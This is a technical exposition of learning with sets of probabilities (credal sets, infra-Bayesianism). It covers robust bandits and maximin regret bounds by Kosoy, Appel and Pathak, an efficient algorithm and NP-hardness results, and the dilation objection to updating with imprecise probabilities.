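Nature moves after seeing the learner's action, so randomizing helps only if each randomized choice, such as "toss a coin between red and black", counts as a single action and the toss happens after Nature's move. Kosoy shows that repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs can be modeled this way. Each mixed strategy is an action, and Nature picks the opponent's move.

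The learner's action can affect how much influence Nature has over the reward. In one of Kosoy's examples there are three outcomes, and only the third earns a reward of 1. The distributions that Nature may use form a line through the uniform distribution. The learner's action rotates this line from an unknown starting angle. At one angle, the third outcome has probability 1/3 everywhere on the line, so Nature can't change the expected reward. At another, Nature can set that probability anywhere from 0 to 1. The learner has to find an action that rotates the line to the first angle, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/3 per round.

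### How this differs from a set of priors

A robust Bayesian analysis also uses a set of probabilities, but the set represents uncertainty about a parameter, and each value of the parameter still fixes one distribution. If a coin lands heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 puts the probability of heads on the next toss between 0.4999 and 0.5001. Under all the model's priors, the coin has one fixed bias, so their predictions soon converge as data accumulate.

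A credal hypothesis might instead be that the probability of heads is always between 0.3 and 0.7 but may change from toss to toss. The same data also fit this hypothesis well, and the probability of heads on the next toss may still be 0.3 under it. Data can refute the hypothesis, as 8,000 heads in 10,000 tosses would, but they can't narrow its interval. A learner can get a narrower interval only by moving to another hypothesis.

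Several credal hypotheses can also be true at once. If the coin is always fair, the intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.4 to 0.6 both contain every distribution that Nature uses. The narrower interval is more useful because it gives a stronger guarantee.

### Learning with finitely many actions

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that a simple strategy works when there are finitely many actions. In most rounds the learner plays the action with the highest average reward so far. In the others it explores by trying all the actions in turn. The rate of exploration falls towards zero, but exploration never stops. For example, the learner could explore only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 100 of the first 10,000 rounds.

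Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let a\* be the action with the highest worst-case value, and let V be that value. The proof is as follows.

1. Whatever Nature has done before, playing a\* has an expected reward of at least V. The learner keeps exploring, so it plays a\* infinitely often. By a version of the law of large numbers that lets Nature react to the past, the average reward of a\* eventually stays above V − ε, for any ε above zero.
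2. From then on, any action that the learner plays for its high average has an average of at least V − ε. Otherwise the learner would have played a\*.
3. Take the last round in which the learner played some action for this reason. Up to that point the action's rewards averaged at least V − ε, and afterwards the learner plays it only to explore.
4. Adding up over all the actions, the learner's total is at least (V − ε)N minus a correction. The correction counts the exploration rounds, the early rounds before step 1 takes hold, and one round per action, which together are a vanishing share of N.

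The average regret therefore tends to zero, although the learner never works out which hypothesis is true and its strategy doesn't use the list of hypotheses.

Nature could try to deceive this learner by making a bad action look good. Suppose action A succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and action B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. Nature holds A at 0.4. It sets B to 0.9 for the first 1,000 plays, so that the learner comes to prefer B, and then lowers it to 0.2. Ignoring chance and exploration, B's average falls to 0.4 after another 2,500 plays, and the learner goes back to A. By then B has produced 900 + 500 = 1,400 successes in 3,500 plays, as many as A would have produced.

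To get the learner to choose B again, Nature would have to raise B's average by letting B succeed in the rounds when the learner explores. Each round in which B does worse than 0.4 then uses up some of the surplus from those earlier successes. Nature also cannot make A look much worse than it is. A may have a run of bad luck, but further exploration corrects the estimate.

This strategy resembles the one in the previous section that copied whichever constant prediction had done best and was wrong in every round, but the benchmark is different. If Nature can see each prediction before it picks the bit, "always predict 0" and "always predict 1" both have a worst-case value of zero, so a learner that is always wrong has no maximin regret. Adding "predict by a coin toss" as a third action raises the benchmark to 1/2, and the learner then finds that action too.

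Kosoy and Pathak note that Exp3, the bandit algorithm from the previous section, also works here. In every round, a\* would have earned at least V on average, whether or not the learner played it. Over N rounds, the best fixed action in hindsight would therefore have earned at least NV on average, so a learner with low regret against that action also has low maximin regret. Credal hypotheses add something new mainly when there are too many actions to try them all.

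### What the traffic controller learns

The traffic problem from the first section has infinitely many actions. In Kosoy's toy city, one road leads from a residential area to the beach and another from the same area to the cinema. A third road crosses both, with traffic lights at both crossings. Each day the learner sets how long each light stays green and red, counts the trips on each road, and tries to keep total waiting time low.

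The two unknown constants the learner has to find are the expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips. Nature chooses how that total splits between beach and cinema, because the split depends on the weather, the films on show and the light settings. For example, drivers might all change their plans when one light's setting passes some threshold.

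Suppose residents make 800 leisure trips a day. A light that is red for r seconds and green for g seconds stops a driver with probability r/(g + r), and a stopped driver waits r/2 seconds on average. If every light is red for 20 seconds and green for 20, the average wait per light is 5 seconds. If the learner extends the green phase for the beach road to 40 seconds, the average wait at that light falls to 3.3 seconds for beach drivers and rises to 13.3 seconds for drivers on the crossing road. The table gives the total waiting time in seconds under the worst split of leisure trips.

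| Light setting | 50 crossing trips | 200 crossing trips |
|---|---|---|
| Equal phases everywhere | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Longer green for the beach road | 4,917 | 7,667 |
| Longer green for the beach and cinema roads | 4,000 | 8,000 |

With 50 crossing trips, the best of these settings favours both leisure roads, and with 200 the best is the equal setting, so the controller needs to know how busy the crossing road is. Favouring only the beach road is never best in the worst case, because everyone might go to the cinema. If everyone went to the beach and there were 50 crossing trips, that setting would reduce the total to 3,583 seconds. The controller gives up this gain because it has no hypothesis about how people split between the beach and the cinema.

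For a real city, Kosoy suggests starting from a model or simulation with unknown parameters. Parameters that hardly change over time become part of the hypothesis, and Nature chooses the ones that may change unpredictably. In another of her examples, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three symptoms. Studies have established how the first symptom responds to the drugs, and how the third responds given which of the other two are present, except for one unknown number in each case that varies by patient. Nobody understands the second symptom well, so the doctor plans for the worst it may do.

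### Learning by enlarging an ellipsoid

To learn about infinitely many actions, the learner needs hypotheses that link them. Kosoy and Pathak study the case where actions and outcomes are points in two balls and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations,

Ba + Cm + d = 0,

where a is the action, m is the mean outcome, and the matrices B and C and the vector d are unknown. Nature may use any distribution whose mean satisfies the equations.

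The equations hold exactly when the combined vector w = (1, a, m) lies in a certain linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin. Learning would be easy if the learner could see the means. Each mean outside the part of the subspace it already knew would add a dimension, which could happen only as often as w has coordinates. But the learner sees only noisy outcomes. It therefore records what it knows as an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions it has observed and thin in the others. The ellipsoid consists of all w with

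wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1,

where V is a matrix that the learner updates. At first V is the identity matrix divided by n, so the ellipsoid is a small ball of radius 1/√n. The algorithm then works through the rounds in blocks of n:

1. For each action a, the learner treats a mean outcome m as possible if (1, a, m) lies in the ellipsoid.
2. If some action has no possible mean, the learner picks that action. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest worst-case reward over its possible means.
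3. It plays this action for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
4. If the vector w formed from the action and this average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid by adding wwᵀ to V. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The learner repeats one action within a block because Nature may use a different distribution in every round. For a fixed action, the permitted means form a convex set, so the average of the means Nature chooses is also permitted. The average of n outcomes differs from this mean by about 1/√n.

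The choice in step 2 is optimistic because the learner starts with few possible means and so tends to overestimate what each action guarantees. If the block average falls inside the ellipsoid, the average reward is at least the worst case that the learner estimated for its chosen action. That estimate is the highest among all the actions, so it is at least the estimate for a\*, which is at least the true worst case for a\* minus about 1/√n. The learner therefore earns at least V minus about 1/√n per round.

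If the average falls outside, the whole block may have gone badly, but this can't happen often. An enlargement multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + wᵀV⁻¹w, which is more than 2 whenever w lies outside the ellipsoid. The volume of the ellipsoid therefore grows by a factor of more than √2 each time. Actions and outcomes are bounded, which limits how large the ellipsoid can become. If w has q coordinates, these facts allow at most about

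q(4 + 2 log₂ n)

enlargements, however many rounds there are.

This bound is useful only over long runs. Kosoy and Pathak choose n to be about N^(2/3). If actions and outcomes are single numbers, so that q is 3, a million rounds make 100 blocks, and the bound allows 92 of them to end in an enlargement. Over a trillion rounds it allows 172 of 10,000. (The next section gives the regret rates, including those of a faster version that cuts bad blocks short.)

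In the traffic example, suppose one block averages 500 beach trips and 300 cinema trips, another averages 200 and 600, and both have 50 crossing trips. An ellipsoid that contains both points also contains every split between them, because ellipsoids are convex. It remains thin in directions that would change the leisure total or the crossing traffic. The reward in this example isn't linear in the light settings, so Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm doesn't directly apply, but Kosoy's earlier algorithm does.

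The learner may never discover the whole subspace. If the split never changes, the learner can't tell whether it is in a city where the split is fixed or one where it may vary, but this does no harm as long as Nature keeps the split constant. Kosoy and Pathak also have to exclude hypotheses whose solutions barely touch the ball of outcomes. For example, a line at a distance of 0.999 from the centre of a disc of radius 1 cuts off a chord about 0.09 long. Moving the line outwards by 0.001 shrinks the chord to a point, so a tiny error in the equations could greatly change what the learner believes Nature can do.

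### Priors over credal hypotheses

A learner can place a prior over credal hypotheses. For each policy, it computes the worst-case expected reward under each hypothesis and averages these values using the prior weights. It then picks the policy with the highest average.

Suppose the learner has to predict a single bit. It gives weight 0.4 to "the bit is 1", 0.2 to "the bit is 0" and 0.4 to "the bit may be anything". Predicting 1 has worst-case values of 1, 0 and 0 under the three hypotheses, for an average of 0.4. A coin toss is worth 0.5 under each, so the learner tosses a coin. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, predicting 1 is worth 0.6 and the learner does that instead. The weight on the third hypothesis determines how cautious it is. (How these weights should change as data arrive is a subject of a later section.)

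The theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class carries over to hypotheses that are credal sets. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the proof is the same, except that worst-case regret under each hypothesis replaces ordinary regret. As in the classical case, computing the optimal policy is usually intractable.

The weights need not be the probabilities of competing alternatives, because several of the hypotheses may be true together. They can instead express how much the learner cares about its regret on each hypothesis, with lower weights for complicated hypotheses that take longer to learn. If the environment satisfies several hypotheses, a separate guarantee holds for each of them, so

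expected total reward ≥ max over true h of (N × V_h − regret on h).

A learner with low regret on every hypothesis therefore secures nearly the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees. The alternating bits satisfy "any sequence is possible", "every fourth bit is 1" and "every even bit is 1". These hypotheses guarantee averages of 1/2, 5/8 and 3/4, so the learner secures about 3/4 in the long run without having to decide which of the three is the real description of the sequence.

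### Environments with states

In a bandit, an action has no built-in effect on what the learner can do later. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports, without proof, a more general result by Kosoy for environments with finitely many states. Each hypothesis gives a credal set for the next state, which depends on the current state and the learner's action, and Nature picks a distribution from that set. The learner sees only an observation that depends on the state. A class of these hypotheses is learnable if each one is communicating, which means that for any two states, the learner has a policy that gets from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever distributions Nature picks from the sets.

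The machine from the section on worst-case choice, which earns nothing once it has broken, is not communicating. It would be communicating if the learner could try to repair it each period, with a probability of success between, say, 0.2 and 0.5. Unlike the decision maker in that section, the learner here must act without knowing the sets.

Credal sets also allow a learner to use a simpler model than the true one. *crisp supra decision processes* introduces such models with a problem about conserving Sumatran tigers. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1% for a large local population and 10% for a small one. A manager can track only whether the population is extinct, and let the risk vary from 1% to 10% instead of modelling the number of tigers. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of essays by Brittany Gelb, notes that a policy for such a coarse model can have performance guarantees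 for the detailed one. Extinction would still be a trap unless the manager could reintroduce tigers.

### The alternating bits

Suppose a learner faces the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … with three credal hypotheses: every even bit is 1, every even bit is 0, and any sequence is possible. The learner follows the best worst-case policy for the most favourable hypothesis consistent with the bits so far. It tosses a coin in every odd round because none of the hypotheses restricts the odd bits.

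If the learner starts with "every even bit is 0", it is wrong in round 2, switches to "every even bit is 1", and is right in every later even round. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes an expected 2,500 correct predictions in odd rounds and 4,999 in even rounds, a total of 7,499. Its average approaches 3/4. The expected total would be the same for any other odd bits, including ones picked by an opponent who can't foresee the coin tosses. If the even bits followed neither rule, the learner would soon refute both and then toss a coin in every round. Its expected total is at least 4,999 on every sequence, only one less than the maximin learner's 5,000.

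The learner never learns that all the odd bits are 0, because none of its hypotheses is about them. Adding the hypothesis "odd bits are 0, even bits are 1" would bring its average close to 1.

The exponential-weights learner with four strategies does better on this sequence, with about 9,916 correct predictions, and has almost the same worst-case guarantee. Whenever all the even bits are 1, either "always predict 1" or "0 at odd places, 1 at even places" is right at least 7,500 times, so the learner's expected number of correct predictions is at least 7,333. Credal hypotheses add little when a short list of strategies covers the problem this well. They are more useful in problems with infinitely many actions, such as the traffic problem.

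## Regret bounds and computing cost of credal-set learning

A credal-set learner is useful in limited time only if its maximin regret per round shrinks fast enough and a computer can carry out its calculations. The most detailed results are for robust bandits in which every credal hypothesis is a set of linear equations. For these, Kosoy proved that maximin regret over T rounds can be kept from growing faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Later work improved the other factors in the bound, extended the rate to environments with states, and found a class of problems that a computer can handle efficiently.

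### The first √T bound

In Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (short for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), each hypothesis is a point with D coordinates. For every action it gives W linear equations that the mean outcome must satisfy. Both the equations and the reward may depend on the action in any continuous way, which is why the algorithm covers the traffic problem. It repeats three steps:

1. Among the hypotheses not yet ruled out, the learner finds the one that guarantees the highest reward, and picks the best action under that hypothesis.
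2. It plays this action repeatedly and averages the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to narrow the set of remaining hypotheses substantially in some direction.
3. If this took τ rounds, the learner rules out every hypothesis that misses the average by more than about 1/√τ, and returns to step 1.

While step 2 continues, the outcomes roughly fit all the remaining hypotheses, including the optimistic one from step 1. The learner therefore earns roughly what that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least what the true one guarantees. After about D² narrowings, ignoring logarithms, the remaining set is too thin to cause much loss. The regret is at most of order

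(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √T,

plus a term that hardly grows with T. The number of actions does not appear, because the learner only ever plays actions that are best under some hypothesis.

The quantity S measures how far the constraints are from being tangent to the outcome space. For example, the possible mean outcomes might form a disc of radius 1, with a hypothesis's equation giving a straight line across it. Nature may choose any mean on the chord, the part of the line inside the disc. For a point on the line just outside the disc, the ratio of its distance from the disc to its distance from the chord is 1 if the line passes through the centre and about 0.8 if it passes 0.6 from the centre. The ratio falls to zero as the line approaches a tangent. S is the smallest such ratio over all hypotheses, actions and points outside the outcome space.

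S matters because the learner knows the line only approximately. If a mean is within a small error of both the line and the disc, its distance from the chord may be about 1/S times that error. For the nearly tangent line in the previous section, which passes 0.999 from the centre, 1/S is about 22. With finitely many outcomes, the outcome space is a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and S is often large. Kosoy shows that S is 1 if the hypothesis fixes the probability of a single event, and at least 1/k if it fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events.

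R works like a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify errors. R can be large if the same change in a hypothesis greatly alters the equations for one action but barely alters them for another.

In the previous section's doctor example, S is 1 and R is at most 12. Kosoy's encoding uses ten coordinates for the five unknown numbers, so D² is 100 and the bound exceeds 1,200√T even before the constants are included. If each month's reward lies between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 2T, so the bound adds no information for the first 360,000 months of treatment. It still shows that the average regret tends to zero, even though there are infinitely many possible treatments and one symptom follows no known rule.

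### Which factors are necessary

Kosoy also proved lower bounds on the regret of every learner. In some problems, regret must grow at least in proportion to D√T, a result that carries over from ordinary linear bandits. In another family of problems, S is 1 but R grows, and once R is about T^(3/2), every learner has regret proportional to T. In any upper bound of the form g(R)√T, g(R) must therefore grow at least as fast as R^(1/3). An upper bound must also grow at least roughly as the square root of 1/S. The upper bound is proportional to R/S and to D², which left considerable room for improvement.

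The lower bound for S also explains why the hypotheses are equations. As S tends to zero in that example, the constraints turn into inequalities, each of which confines the mean outcome to one side of a plane through a ball. If the ball has d dimensions, regret can then be of order

T^((d−3)/(d−1)),

which is T^0.8 for d = 11 and T^0.98 for d = 101. Such a simple constraint as "the mean lies on this side of some plane" may thus take extremely long to learn when there are infinitely many actions. With a few actions, the shape of the credal sets doesn't matter, because the learner can try every action.

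Regret can also grow much more slowly than √T. Kosoy considers hypotheses that are at least as optimistic as the true one but recommend an inferior action. The problem has a gap g if, for any such hypothesis, the mean outcomes it allows for that action are always at least g away from those the true hypothesis allows. The learner then soon detects its mistake, and regret grows only as the logarithm of T. One sufficient condition is that, even in the most favorable case, no inferior action yields more than the best action's guaranteed reward minus g. In an ordinary bandit, the average rewards only need to differ.

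This faster rate applies to some repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs. In those games Exp3, the adversarial bandit algorithm from an earlier section, has a bound of order √T. But the logarithmic bound has a very large coefficient. If each player has two strategies and g is 0.1, the logarithmic bound is smaller than Exp3's bound only after more than 200 billion rounds, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

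### Trading reward for information

Appel and Kosoy developed a theory for credal hypotheses of any form. In each round, their learner has an estimate that gives one probability distribution over outcomes for every action. It then asks how well each hypothesis fits the estimate. An ordinary distance between sets would be misleading here. If the estimate is a fair coin, a hypothesis that allows any probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.7 fits it perfectly, although the hypothesis also allows other coins. The one-directional distance from a set A to a set B is

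D(A → B) = max over P in A of min over Q in B of D(P, Q),

where D(P, Q) is the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. The distance from the fair coin to the interval is 0. In the other direction it is about 0.145, because the interval contains coins that are not fair.

The learner must choose between earning the reward it expects and testing hypotheses that might guarantee more. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient to measure this trade-off for ordinary hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy adapted it to credal ones. The learner picks the probability of taking each action. An imaginary opponent then picks hypotheses that guarantee much more than the learner expects to earn, but whose average squared distance from the estimate, over the learner's actions, is at most ε². The opponent may also use a hypothesis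 that exceeds this limit, but with reduced weight. The coefficient is the learner's regret when it chooses the best possible probabilities against this opponent.

Suppose each action either succeeds and earns 1 or fails and earns 0. The learner estimates that a familiar action succeeds half the time and a new one 40% of the time. One hypothesis agrees with the estimate. A rival agrees about the familiar action, but says that the new one succeeds at least 80% of the time. If the learner never tries the new action, it can't tell the hypotheses apart, and loses 0.3 per round if the rival is true. Trying it in a share p of rounds costs 0.1p according to the estimate, but raises the rival's average squared distance to 0.088p. When this is above ε², the opponent can give the rival a weight of only ε²/(0.088p), and the regret is

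0.1p + 0.3ε²/(0.088p).

For ε = 0.1, the best choice is p ≈ 0.58, with a regret of about 0.12 per round. For ε = 0.01, both p and the regret are ten times smaller. A longer run allows a smaller ε because the learner can detect smaller differences between hypotheses.

Appel and Kosoy proved that the total regret is at most

2T × (coefficient at ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

β limits the total squared distance from the estimates to the true hypothesis, α limits the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. If β grows slowly and the coefficient is proportional to ε, as in the example, the first term grows roughly as √T.

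### An estimator that works like a prediction market

An estimate close to the true hypothesis can overstate the reward by a lot when hypotheses are credal, but not when they are ordinary. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a true hypothesis that an action earns at least 0.7. If the action always earns 0.8 and the learner keeps estimating 0.9, the estimate fits the hypothesis perfectly but is too high in every round.

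Averaging past outcomes doesn't solve this problem, because Nature may change its behaviour. Suppose the action earns 0.9 for the first 5,000 rounds and 0.7 for the next 5,000. The average falls slowly after the change, and by round 10,000 the estimates have overstated the reward by about 693 in total. Over a million rounds split the same way, the total would be about 69,300, so the overstatement per round does not shrink. Averages were enough for the strategy with finitely many actions in the previous section because an early surplus made up for a later shortfall, but the bound above counts every overstatement in α.

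Appel and Kosoy instead compute the estimate as if it were the price in a prediction market. The market has an imaginary bettor for each hypothesis, a pessimist who bets that rewards will be lower than estimated, and a third kind of bettor that exists only to prevent division by zero. The algorithm sets the estimate so that the bets leave the bettors' total wealth unchanged whatever the outcome.

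A hypothesis's bettor bets only if the estimate lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The bettor for "every even-numbered bit is 1" therefore never bets on an odd bit. Suppose the market gives the next even bit a probability of one half of being 1. The bettor's wealth rises by 71% if the bit is 1 and falls by 71% if it is 0. If the hypothesis is true and the estimates keep disagreeing with it, this wealth grows. But one bettor can't own more than the whole market, so the disagreement must stop. If |H| is the number of hypotheses, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total squared distance is at most

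β = ln(2|H|/δ),

however many rounds there are. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is about 12.2, close to what Bayesian updating achieves with ordinary hypotheses.

The pessimist prevents the estimates from being too high for long. This bettor's wealth would also grow without limit if they were, so the total overstatement is at most

α = √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With δ = 0.01, that is about 470 over 10,000 rounds and 4,700 over a million.

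For infinite classes, the learner runs the market on finitely many hypotheses, chosen so that every hypothesis in the class is close to one of them, and slightly enlarges the credal set of each chosen hypothesis. In the linear case with finitely many actions and outcomes, this method reduces the factor D² in Kosoy's bound to D, which matches the dependence on D for ordinary linear bandits.

Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret don't match in general. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, for example, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order T^(1/2), apart from estimation errors. If it shrinks as the cube root of ε, the bounds are of order T^(5/6) and T^(3/4). If it is proportional to ε, the lower bound doesn't apply. Together, the bounds still imply that regret can grow as some power of T below 1 if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive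 power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power of ε.

### Unknown robust Markov decision processes

The same theory covers a learner that plays repeated episodes of a robust Markov decision process whose sets of transition probabilities it does not know. Each episode counts as one round, the action is a whole policy for the episode, and the outcome is everything that happens in it. With T episodes of H steps, S states (S now counts states and has nothing to do with tangency) and A actions, Appel and Kosoy obtain maximin regret of order

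H√(S³AT),

compared with H²(SAT²)^(1/3) for the algorithm that Tian and colleagues had published in 2020, again ignoring logarithms. They assume that some behaviour open to Nature keeps the expected total reward at or below 1 from every point in an episode. Tian and colleagues did not, which accounts for one of the two factors of H in their bound.

The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes T but faster with the number of states S. With both bounds on the same reward scale, the new one is smaller only when T exceeds about S⁷A, where A is the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 6.4 billion episodes, so the earlier bound may be better for any realistic run. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient. They mention an efficient √T algorithm for when the learner can see the opponent's actions, but that assumption is unnatural if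 the opponent, Nature, only stands for the parts of the world that the learner can't model. It is an open question whether an efficient √T algorithm exists without that assumption.

### An efficient algorithm

Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in T, and its regret is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T raised to a fixed power below 1. They found such a learner for the linear problems on two balls described in the previous section.

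The first algorithm, which enlarges an ellipsoid after blocks of n rounds, has total regret of about n + T/√n over T rounds. Setting n to about T^(2/3) minimizes this, giving total regret of about T^(2/3).

The second algorithm doesn't wait for the end of a block if the outcomes are surprising. It no longer excludes outcomes outside the ellipsoid. Instead, it scores each action by

min over y of (reward + λ × p(y)),

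where p(y) is a penalty that increases as the mean outcome y moves away from the centre of the ellipsoid. The learner plays the action with the highest score and recomputes the average outcome after every round. It ends the block when the number of rounds times the penalty of the average reaches 1. A very surprising average ends the block almost at once. A block of n rounds then costs about λ + n/λ, and the number of blocks grows only as the logarithm of T. Choosing λ ≈ √T gives total regret of order √T. No learner can improve on this rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

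Choosing the action is the hard part computationally, because the learner has to find the worst outcome for each of infinitely many actions and then pick the action whose worst outcome is best. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the search for the worst outcome into a maximization, so the problem becomes a single maximization with six quadratic constraints. The number of constraints does not grow with the dimension, so an algorithm that Daniel Bienstock published in 2016 can solve the problem in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

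Even an efficient algorithm may need a very long run before its regret bound falls below the largest possible regret. If actions and outcomes are single numbers, the reward equals the outcome, and S is 1, the explicit bound does so only after more than ten billion rounds. Actual regret may be far lower than this worst-case bound. Kosoy and Pathak report that the language model GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve their bound from T^(2/3) to √T, and that AI models drafted the detailed proofs under their direction.

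### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard. An efficient learner for any of them would give efficient, possibly randomized algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think this is impossible.

Most of the proofs show that planning, which means finding the best action when the true hypothesis is known, is already hard. Learning is at least as hard as planning, because a planner can use a learner. The planner runs the learner in a simulation where Nature always picks an almost worst outcome under the known hypothesis. If the learner's average regret is small, an action drawn at random from the simulated rounds is probably close to the best one.

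One proof keeps the ball of outcomes but replaces the ball of actions by a cube. It uses the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The bandit is built as follows:

1. An action assigns each point i a number x_i between −1 and 1.
2. An outcome has one coordinate for each of the m links and an extra coordinate s, which is the reward.
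3. The hypothesis requires the mean of the coordinate for a link between i and j to equal (x_i − x_j)/(4m). It leaves s free.

The outcome must lie in a ball of radius 1, so its squared coordinates sum to at most 1. Nature makes s as negative as the ball allows. The learner can limit the damage by making the link coordinates large, which leaves less room for s. It therefore wants to maximize the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over all links. Moving any x_i to either −1 or 1 can always be done without lowering this sum, so some best action divides the points into two groups. Each link between the groups contributes 4 to the sum, and every other link contributes 0. With k links between the groups, the guaranteed reward is

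−√(1 − k/(4m²)).

For a triangle of three linked points, putting one point in its own group cuts two links and guarantees a reward of about −0.972, while putting all three together guarantees −1. The best action thus solves the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. The guaranteed rewards for cutting k and k − 1 links differ by at least 1/(8m²), so a learner with low enough regret would find the largest cut after a polynomial number of rounds.

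A similar proof shows hardness when the actions form a ball and the outcomes form a simplex. This is a serious restriction, because a simplex is the natural outcome space when there are finitely many outcomes, as in the doctor's problem. No single learner can efficiently handle every problem of this kind unless the hard problems above have efficient algorithms. Individual problems of this kind may still be easy. Planning is also hard when both spaces are balls if the coefficients of the outcome may depend on the action, as Kosoy's original setting allows.

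By contrast, the problem is easy when the actions form a simplex and the outcomes form a ball, because the learner only needs to run Exp3 on the corners of the simplex. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which learning is hard even though planning is easy. An earlier section gave hardness results as a reason to give up competing with the best fixed strategy. The results here show that learning can still be hard with the lower maximin benchmark.

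### What √T means here

The table compares the results, ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on T except where shown.

| Setting | Benchmark | Regret | Main assumptions | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear bandit | Best action's expected reward | √T | Mean reward is a fixed linear function of the action | Polynomial for a ball of actions |
| Linear robust bandit (Kosoy) | Maximin value | √T, or log T with a gap | Linear equations, not tangent to the outcome space | Not analysed |
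| General robust bandit (Appel and Kosoy) | Maximin value | Depends on the coefficient; √T in the linear case | Small estimation errors | Not efficient in general |
| Unknown robust Markov decision process (Appel and Kosoy) | Maximin value | H√(S³AT) | Finitely many states and actions, limited total reward | Not efficient |
| Linear robust bandit on balls (Kosoy and Pathak) | Maximin value | √T | Linear reward, equations not tangent to the ball | Polynomial |
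| The same with a simplex of outcomes or a cube of actions | Maximin value | Any fixed power of T below 1 | As above | NP-hard |

The √T in the first row has a different meaning because the learner there competes with the best action for the actual environment. That guarantee also requires each action's mean reward to stay fixed. In the traffic example with 50 crossing trips a day, a controller that always favours both leisure roads has zero maximin regret among the three settings compared in the previous section. But if everyone goes to the beach every day, it loses 417 seconds a day compared with the setting that favours only the beach road, or more than four million seconds over 10,000 days.

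Adding a more specific hypothesis, such as "everyone goes to the beach", raises the benchmark whenever that hypothesis is true and it guarantees more than the others do. It may also increase the factor in front of √T by adding coordinates to the class or bringing a constraint closer to tangency.

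## Do sets of probabilities allow consistent choices over time?

The regret bounds for credal-set learners apply to a policy the learner fixes before the first round. A learner could instead update its credal set after each observation and reapply the maximin rule, but its choices may then conflict with the plan it judged best at the start. This possible conflict is the main Bayesian objection to making decisions with sets of probabilities.

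A learner with a single prior does not have this problem. Its expected reward from a plan is

E[reward] = Σ P(o) × E[reward | o],

where the sum runs over the possible observations o. Each term can be maximized separately, so the best plan consists of the best response to each observation. The learner is therefore dynamically consistent, which means that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. With a credal set, the distribution that is worst for the whole plan may not be the one that is worst after a particular observation. The best plan may then include responses that look bad once the observation arrives.

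### Dilation

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin about which the learner knows nothing, so that the second coin's probability of heads, x, may be anything from 0 to 1. The learner sees neither coin but hears whether they match. For every x, the probability of a match is ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½. Both coins land heads with probability ½x, so

P(fair coin landed heads | match) = ½x / ½ = x.

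If the coins don't match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is 1 − x. Before the learner heard whether the coins matched, this probability was exactly one half. Afterwards it ranges from 0 to 1, whichever answer the learner hears. Dilation is an update that widens the range of probabilities for an event whatever the learner observes. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of it in 1993.

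Dilation can make free information harmful. Consider a bet that pays $100 if the fair coin landed heads. Its lower expectation is $50 before the learner hears whether the coins match, and $0 after either answer. If the alternative is a sure $40, a maximin learner takes the bet if it decides before hearing and the $40 if it decides after. It would therefore pay up to $10 not to hear the answer. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. More data may not help, because *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation also occurs in the large-sample limit of certain robust Bayesian models.

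The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a related objection by the philosopher Roger White. The learner knows that its probability for heads will soon be the interval from 0 to 1. The reflection principle says that present beliefs should match expected future beliefs, so the learner should already have that interval. But the coin is fair, so one half seems clearly right.

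One reply is that the news of a match can be relevant to the fair coin, since it is irrelevant only if x is one half. If x were 0.9, a Bayesian who heard "match" would raise the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9, and nobody would object. The philosophers Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler stress that dilation occurs only when some dependence of this kind has not been ruled out.

The philosopher James Joyce replies that the interval for one event is only part of the learner's state of belief. Every distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to the coins showing the same face after "match", and probability 0 after "no match". The two updated sets therefore differ, although both give the interval from 0 to 1 for heads. Each distribution also satisfies the reflection principle by itself, because its new probability for heads is equally likely to be x or 1 − x, and these average to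 one half.

These replies explain why the interval widens, but the learner would still pay $10 to avoid the news. The learner has no reason to pay if it chooses a whole plan in advance and keeps to it. The plan "take the bet whatever the answer" has a lower expectation of $50, the same as the bet without the news.

### Belief inertia

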